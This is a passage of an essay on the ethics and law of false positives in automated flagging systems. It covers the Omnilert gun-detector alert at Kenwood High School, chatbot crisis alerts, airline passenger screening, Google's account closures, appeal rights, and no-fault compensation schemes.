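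A more serious weakness is that hardly anyone may know the feature exists. When an NPR producer opened a new ChatGPT account in September 2026, nothing in the sign-up process mentioned it. When she asked the chatbot's voice mode about it directly, it first suggested that she was thinking of another app, then explained that it can't notify anyone unless the user has set up a contact. OpenAI described adoption as "good" but gave no figures. If one user in 50 had named a contact, even a perfect detector would lead to no alert in 49 out of 50 crises.

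An alert sent without asking reaches far more people than one that requires consent. But OpenAI could close much of that gap by asking every adult, when they open an account, to name a contact or decline. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency. I think OpenAI should try this before anyone concludes that requiring consent leads to too many deaths. For people who still decline, a police visit is defensible only when the danger is immediate and nobody gentler can reach them in time.

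Teenagers have less say, because their alerts go to their parents. That is usually right, since parents know their child and can act at once. But it can go badly wrong when the parents are causing the child's distress, and a teenager who fears this may stop confiding. Letting teenagers add a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would give them some of the choice adults have.

### How many false alarms will travellers accept?

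Travellers are in a weaker position than ChatGPT's users. European law requires airlines to send passengers' booking records to the authorities, whose software compares the records with police databases and suspicious patterns. The airlines mention this in their privacy policies, but a passenger who objects can avoid it only by not flying. The authorities keep the patterns secret, and governments do not have to report how often the software is wrong.

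*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) reports a survey of 1,550 Finnish adults on how many false alarms the public would accept. About half were asked about air travel and half about ferries. Each person read a scenario with 200 passengers, some of whom software had flagged. The police examined the records of everyone flagged, kept up to four real threats from boarding and cleared between 1 and 30 innocent people, who boarded without ever learning of the check. Respondents then chose whether to prioritize catching criminals or protecting innocent passengers' privacy.

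Someone who chose security after reading about 10 false alarms would presumably accept more than 10, and someone who chose privacy would accept fewer. Wernick and colleagues estimated from many such answers that people would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers and 22 per 200 ferry passengers. Women accepted about 29% more false alarms than men.

If the real system were 99.9% accurate, it would wrongly flag roughly 1 passenger in 1,000, or about 500,000 a year in the EU. The Finns were apparently willing to accept a rate more than 100 times as high.

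But respondents don't seem to have weighed false alarms against security. The number of real threats caught made no detectable difference to their answers, although it makes far more sense to search 26 innocent people's records to catch four criminals than to catch none. Wernick and colleagues suggest that Finns have unusually high trust in their police, and that respondents may have thought false alarms happen to other people. Only 2.1% described themselves as belonging to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland. The innocent passengers in the story also caught their flights, so the estimates don't show how many people the public would let the police detain at the gate.

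Even taken at face value, the estimates are not evidence of general agreement. The figure of 26 is the median of the statistical model, so at that number about half of the respondents would already put privacy first.

Suppose the police wrongly stop a man at the airport and he misses his flight. If he knew the risk and chose to fly because he valued the security, he accepted some chance of this. If he objected all along, other people cannot consent for him by answering a survey, since they can give up only their own complaints. A law can still require him to stop and answer questions. That authority is strongest when the people who made the law face the same risk as he does. If the software mostly flags people who share his background, the majority has agreed to a burden that falls mostly on others.

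The law's authority is weaker still when the error rate is secret, because voters and judges can't knowingly accept an error rate they haven't been told. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments may not screen every flight within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat, and that a person has to check each flag before the authorities act on it, but it did not address the effect of the low base rate. Publishing the error rate would not reveal which patterns the software looks for, so the need to keep those patterns secret is no reason to withhold it.

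### People nobody asks

Pedestrians never accept a robotaxi company's terms. In August 2023, California's regulators allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour, over city officials' objections. Less than two months later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The permission was lawful, but the people who faced most of the risk had the least influence over it, because the state could overrule their city.

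Still, pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either. If lack of consent were a decisive objection, it would rule out all traffic, so it gives us no reason to prefer human drivers, who by Waymo's figures injure pedestrians far more often than its cars do. But consent should affect the terms on which a regulator admits the new cars. A passenger can accept some danger in exchange for a cheap ride, while a pedestrian gets nothing in exchange. A regulator should therefore require that pedestrians end up at least as safe as before, however much passengers save.

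Parents usually consent for their children, for instance to a vaccination. This doesn't work in child protection, where the parent may be the danger. Allegheny County lets parents opt out of Hello Baby, a separate programme that scores newborns to offer their families help. It could not sensibly offer the same choice for reports of abuse, because parents who were hurting a child would probably opt out. The child can't choose either, and may grow up to resent either a visit or the lack of one.

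American courts deal with a similar problem by appointing a guardian to speak for the child once an abuse case comes before a judge. By then, the county has already used the score in deciding whether to visit the family. It could appoint someone with the same duty much earlier, when it decides which facts the score may use and how high a score should lead to a visit.

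## What is owed to people who are wrongly flagged

Pupils can't opt out of their school's security cameras, so the school can't use consent to justify a gun detector wrongly flagging them. The school may owe a wrongly flagged pupil a quick correction, a chance to appeal, or money. How much it owes depends largely on what people do after the flag, because the same false positive can end with an official cancelling the alert or with police pointing guns at teenagers.

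### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert Gun Detect, software that searches images from thousands of cameras for objects that look like firearms. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, who was 16, was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. The times below come from a joint statement by the school district and the police, reprinted in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*. Some details come from the students' later legal complaint, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026).

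| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The software reports a gun with 90% confidence. Omnilert's own reviewers miss the mistake and forward the alert to school and police officials. |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police officer look at the image, see no gun and cancel the alert. |
| 7:17 | The principal, who has not noticed the cancellation, reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local station. |
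| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

According to the complaint, at least six police cars came. Officers with guns drawn ordered the four students to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and found no weapon. Three of the four were not in the flagged picture, according to Kiss FM Louisville's *High School Students Sue Over AI System That Flagged Doritos Bag* (2026). One officer told them as he left, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem".

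The false positive had done almost no harm by 7:06, and it would have done no more if the principal had seen the cancellation. AI Incident Database's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025) records another Omnilert alert in the same district, where staff moved students while the police checked the school and found no threat. The software made the same kind of mistake both times. A company that sells a detector therefore can't estimate *C*, the harm of a wrong flag, without knowing what its customers will do with an alert.

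### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education published the findings of its investigation in November 2025. According to the local news site The Banner, they mostly concerned people and their use of phones. Someone who zoomed in on the image on a phone could easily miss the text message cancelling the alert, as the principal had. The district said it had trained its principals in person, but it had no attendance records to prove it.

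Fifteen people received the alert, five from the schools and ten from the police. Alerting more people makes it less likely that all of them will miss a real gun, but it also gives more people the chance to act on a false alert. If each of the 15 had a 1-in-1,000 chance of calling the police about a cancelled alert, 1,000 cancelled alerts would lead to about 15 needless visits. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get the alerts and moving from text messages to an app that shows everyone the same thing.

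The students' lawyers go further, according to *Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. They want the police dispatch system to log cancellations automatically, dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. The last requirement would be too strict for a principal who can see a gun in the corridor, but it is sensible for one who has only the picture the reviewers have already rejected.

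The inspector general found that the software "did not show any bias", because it looks at moving objects and does not consider race or gender. This argument is weak because COMPAS didn't use race either, yet its error rates differed between black and white defendants. To test for bias, someone would have to compare how often the detector wrongly flags students of different races who are holding ordinary objects. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which no one can learn by studying the software.

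Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said its system had responded as designed. The district's superintendent agreed that it "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. The software is meant to send doubtful images to people who can check them, so they have a point. But the district also pays for Omnilert's staff to check those images first, and the staff let this one through. A cancellation that is easy to miss on a phone would also be a design fault.

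The best figures on the detector's errors are in Matthews (2026), *What is Omnilalert?*, which also draws on the inspector general's report. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software first flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it sent to the schools over two years required a call to the police. So for every 10,000 objects flagged, the schools got about 400 alerts, and fewer than 4 of those required a call to the police. The complaint's claim that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives goes slightly too far, because some showed replica guns or other objects worth checking.

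A rate of 1 in 100 is high enough to justify asking an official to look at a picture, but far too low to justify sending armed officers. At that rate, the software's 90% confidence cannot have meant a nine-in-ten chance of a gun unless most other alerts came with much lower figures.

The benefits of weapon detectors are harder to measure. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) found no definitive research showing that any kind reduces incidents, although seven school districts told the centre that their detectors had made schools safer.

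In November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and several officials. The complaint accuses the schools of using the detector "with no standards or protocols" against false alerts (quoted in Griffith (2026), *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). That seems exaggerated, because by the district's account principals received alerts only for their information and the district's safety office decided whether to call the police. The stronger charge is that nothing stopped a principal who didn't follow the procedure.

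### Appeals

The students had no time to appeal before the police arrived. When a flag can lead to violence within minutes, the only useful safeguard is a check before anyone acts on it. Appeals matter when the consequences last, as with a closed account or an official finding of child abuse.

In 2022 Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* reported on two fathers, in San Francisco and Houston, who had photographed their small sons' genitals for a doctor in February 2021. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and the company closed both men's accounts and reported them. Police in both cities cleared the men. The San Francisco father lost his email, his photographs and his phone number, since Google also ran his phone service. The detective who cleared him couldn't reach him because neither his number nor his email address worked. The father appealed to Google and sent it the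 police report, but still didn't get his account back.

Google's human reviewers could see the pictures but not the messages from the doctor's office, and they had not prevented the mistake. Another review of the same pictures would have added little. An appeal is most useful when the flagged person can supply evidence that the first reviewer lacked and the company has to consider it. At Kenwood the correction never reached the principal in time, while Google received the correction but did not have to act on it.

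Europeans now have more rights than those fathers had. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that stores users' content must give reasons when it closes an account for breaking the law or its rules. Larger online platforms must also give users six months to complain for free, and may not let software alone decide the complaint. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute body, though its decisions aren't binding. But the Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, so private photo storage probably falls outside the rules on complaints, and conversations with a chatbot may too.

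European data protection law gives people a right to contest decisions that have serious effects on them and that software makes alone. A company can often avoid this rule by having an employee approve each decision. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender relies on it heavily. The same reasoning might apply to a risk score that reviewers nearly always follow.

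Americans have no general right to appeal when a company closes their account, and federal law shields companies from most claims over their reports of child exploitation. Parents have more recourse against the state. To receive certain federal grants, states must let people appeal an official finding of abuse or neglect, but parents can't challenge a risk score that the agency never discloses.

People can't appeal against a report they don't know about. A chatbot company that reports a user to the police has good reason not to tell the user while there may be danger. Once the police have closed the case, that reason is usually gone, and the company should tell the user what it reported and correct its own records.

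### Why those who benefit should pay

An appeal can restore an account but can't undo an armed search, and the case for paying people who were wrongly searched doesn't depend on anyone having behaved badly. During a storm in 1905, a ship's crew kept their vessel tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, and the waves drove it against the dock. The state's Supreme Court ruled that the crew had acted prudently but that the ship's owner still had to pay $500 for the damage, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. Similarly, a county that runs a gun detector to protect all its pupils harms the few it wrongly flags. Those few shouldn't have to bear that harm alone, even if running the detector is reasonable.

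Contractualists can reach a similar conclusion by comparing rules. Endörfer considers three rules for the case of the people under the flight paths: ban flying, allow it without compensation, or allow it with compensation. If compensation costs nobody very much, the people on the ground can reasonably reject the rule that denies it to them. Ex ante and ex post contractualists can agree on this much, but they have trouble agreeing on who should get the money.

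Suppose it takes $500,000 to make up for a lost arm. The airlines could pay that sum to each of the ten or so people who will be injured by falling parts, or they could give 50 cents in advance to each of the ten million people at risk. Both plans cost $5 million, and both are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand, so an ex ante contractualist has no reason to prefer the first. If the airlines raised the advance payment to $1, an ex ante contractualist would favour the second plan and hold that the farmer who lost his arm is owed nothing more, a result Endörfer calls callous.

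A flagging system could use the same arrangement. In the worked example, ten people in a million are wrongly reported to the police. If it costs $50,000 to remedy the harm to each of them, the company could instead spend the same total on taking 50 cents off every user's bill.

One reply is that people are averse to risk, so they would rather have the insurance than the 50 cents. Endörfer answers that a slightly larger payment would change their minds. Suppose money is worth five times as much to people after they lose an arm. Then any advance payment above $2.50 would be better than the insurance. The total would rise from $5 million to $25 million, but contractualists don't add up small costs to different people, and 100 million passengers would each pay only 20 cents more.

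Another reply is that we have a duty to help an injured farmer whatever we paid him beforehand. Endörfer thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the duty covers only emergency care, the farmer still ends up much worse off than he needs to be. If it covers the full $500,000, then ex post contractualists can permit flying too, and the ex ante version loses its main advantage of forbidding less.

The second half of the dilemma is weaker than the first. A theory can lose an advantage over its rival without being callous, and ex ante contractualism would keep some of its advantage, since no payment makes up for a death. Ex ante contractualists could therefore accept a generous duty to help. But they would have to base that duty on the harm people actually suffer, which their theory otherwise discounts, so Endörfer seems right that prospects alone can't explain it. A consequentialist can explain the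 duty more easily, because $500,000 does far more good for someone who has just lost an arm than 50 cents does for each of a million people.

### How vaccine injury schemes work

Governments already run schemes that pay the few people whom a protective measure harms. The best-known American scheme dates from 1986, after lawsuits over a childhood vaccine had driven several manufacturers out of the market. Congress wanted to keep the rest in business and still pay injured children. As the scheme stood in 2025, a claim went through these steps:

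1. The injured person, or a parent, filed a claim against the government rather than the manufacturer, usually within three years of the first symptoms. In most cases, the effects had to have lasted more than six months.
2. Government doctors read the medical records and advised whether the claim qualified.
3. An official called a special master compared the injury with a published table. If the table listed the injury and it had begun within the stated time, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours, the law presumed that the vaccine was the cause unless the government could prove otherwise. For any other injury, the claimant had to show that the vaccine was more likely than not to blame.
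4. A successful claimant received money for care and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, without having to prove that anyone was at fault. The scheme also paid the lawyers, even for many claims that failed.
5. A claimant who was dissatisfied could turn down the award and sue the manufacturer, although the law ruled out most such suits.

A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine protects against funded the scheme. By 2025 it had paid out more than $5 billion to about 12,000 people. Many claims have taken years, and lawyers argue over injuries that the table does not list. Still, the scheme has paid many people who could never have proved that a manufacturer did anything wrong.

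### What would carry over to false positives

Proving that a flag caused harm is often easier than proving that a vaccine did. Doctors may never know whether a vaccine caused a child's seizures, but the timestamped messages at Kenwood show how the alert led to the search. Harm from risk scores is harder to prove, since nobody can tell which visits the scores caused.

The difficult part is proving that the flag was wrong. A child injured by a vaccine is clearly blameless, whereas the Brazilian farmer whom OpenAI reported may or may not have planned to kill his son. A table like the one for vaccines could settle the clearer cases. It might list situations in which a flag is presumed wrongful, such as when police search someone because of a gun alert and find no weapon, or when a company closes an account over suspected child abuse and the police find no crime. Compensation could be lower for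 people who helped to cause the mistake, such as the South Korean man who joked about blowing up Anthropic's headquarters, than for people like Allen, who was only eating crisps.

A scheme for schools would be cheap. Baltimore County budgets $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring, or $5.09 per student, which implies about 110,000 students. An extra dollar per student would raise $110,000 a year, enough to pay $25,000 to each of the four Kenwood students. The vaccine tax would be a poor model in one respect, because it is the same for safer and riskier vaccines. That matters less for vaccines, since a regulator has to approve each one before sale. Gun detectors need no such approval, so a company whose alerts lead to more wrongful searches should pay a higher rate.

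Money is least useful for the harms that matter most here. The vaccine scheme's largest awards are for medical care and lost earnings, and it caps payments for suffering, which is usually most of the harm to someone wrongly arrested. Allen's grandfather said that the boy was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him. Germany pays people for time in custody if a court later acquits them, whether or not the police were at fault, and in 2020 it set the rate for the loss of liberty at €75 a day. At that rate, the Brazilian farmer would receive about €4,000 for his 54 days in custody, and few people would accept that trade.

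No sum would compensate parents whose child grew up with another family because of a mistake. The parents suing near Pittsburgh say this may happen to them. Endörfer thinks ex post contractualists should forbid a practice that causes such harms unless it prevents a greater number of comparable harms. An agency that separates families therefore has to rely much more on preventing errors than on paying for them. When it does make a mistake, it first owes the family a quick review and, if the child would be safe, the child's return.

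Some remedies, such as an apology, are easy to provide. Omnilert told a newspaper it was "truly sorry" for the students' fear, but only after they sued. The complaint says that the principal never apologised to the students and that she texted colleagues "It was a bag of chips" with laughing emojis. The police can also make sure a wrongful search leaves no record that might count against a student later.

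### What the law offers now

American law mostly requires victims to prove fault. The Kenwood students accuse the police of an unlawful search, and Omnilert and the schools of negligence. The claim against the police may fail because officers are often immune from damages unless earlier cases clearly show that what they did was illegal, and these officers had been told that someone had a weapon. Omnilert can argue that the principal's call, 11 minutes after the cancellation, was the real cause of the search. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) presents the case as a test for the whole industry.

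Even a strong claim can take years. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 in 2024, more than four years after his wrongful arrest.

Omnilert is also being sued over a gun its software missed. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot a 16-year-old girl dead, and the software gave no warning before the shooting began. A survivor accuses Omnilert of selling a defective product, failing to warn schools about its limits and making misleading claims, according to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026). Omnilert says the gunman was not close enough to the cameras. Making the software more sensitive would reduce the risk of missing a gun, as at Antioch, but increase the risk of a false alarm, as at Kenwood. Clear information about how often the detector makes each error would help schools prepare for both.

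In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove. The manufacturer can't reduce its liability just because somebody else's mistake contributed to the harm, so Omnilert's argument about the principal would be much weaker under the directive. The table shows which harms the directive covers, assuming a defect caused them.

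| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A detector misses a gun, and someone is shot | Yes |
| An armed search leaves a student with a diagnosed anxiety disorder | Yes, because it includes medically recognised psychological harm |
| An armed search terrifies a student but causes no illness | No |
| An innocent user spends weeks in custody | Not for the lost liberty itself |
| A false report costs someone a job | No, because the loss is purely financial |
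| A company's software destroys a family's photographs | Yes, if it destroys the data and nobody used them for work |

Missed dangers usually lead to physical injury, while false positives usually lead to fear, lost liberty or a damaged reputation. The directive therefore gives manufacturers a stronger reason to avoid missing dangers than to avoid flagging innocent people, which could lead them to set lower thresholds for flagging people. The European Commission proposed a law to make other claims over AI easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025. Wrongly flagged people can still claim for distress under data protection law, but only if somebody broke that law, and an honest mistake may not break it.

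A no-fault scheme would reduce this imbalance by making false positives expensive too. But an operator that paid for every wrongful flag and for no missed case would instead have an incentive to flag too few people. Ideally, operators would pay for both kinds of error in proportion to the harm they cause.

### Does paying for errors buy permission to make them?

Endörfer quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's worry that compensation could become "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends". It would be wrong to let people fire a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, even if they paid generously for any injury. Endörfer argues that some conduct is objectionable in itself, for example because it is discriminatory or threatens people's autonomy, and that money doesn't change that. If a detector flagged black students more often because its makers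 had never tested it on them, paying those students would not make it acceptable to leave the detector unchanged.

Some evidence suggests that a price can weaken people's sense of obligation. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had six Israeli day-care centres introduce a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting now seemed to think they were paying for a service. A company that feels no guilt to begin with may respond to a large enough fine by making fewer mistakes, but a school district may not, because taxpayers would pay the fine.

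The objection is a good reason not to rely on payment alone. Endörfer takes from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai the principle that people can reasonably reject a risk if a less risky arrangement would bring a similar benefit. On that principle, compensation is appropriate for the errors that remain after an operator has taken reasonable precautions, but it doesn't excuse the operator from taking them. The software's mistake at 7:04 may have been hard to avoid, but the principal's call at 7:17 was easy to avoid, because a dispatcher who could see the cancellation would have had no reason to send anyone. The students are therefore right to seek, in addition to damages, a court order that stops the county from using the detector until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts and passing on cancellations.

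A compensation scheme could make errors harder to ignore. Few people whom a chatbot company wrongly reports to the police have any reason to come forward. If they could claim a fixed sum without going to court, more of them would, and the scheme could publish the number of successful claims against each operator.
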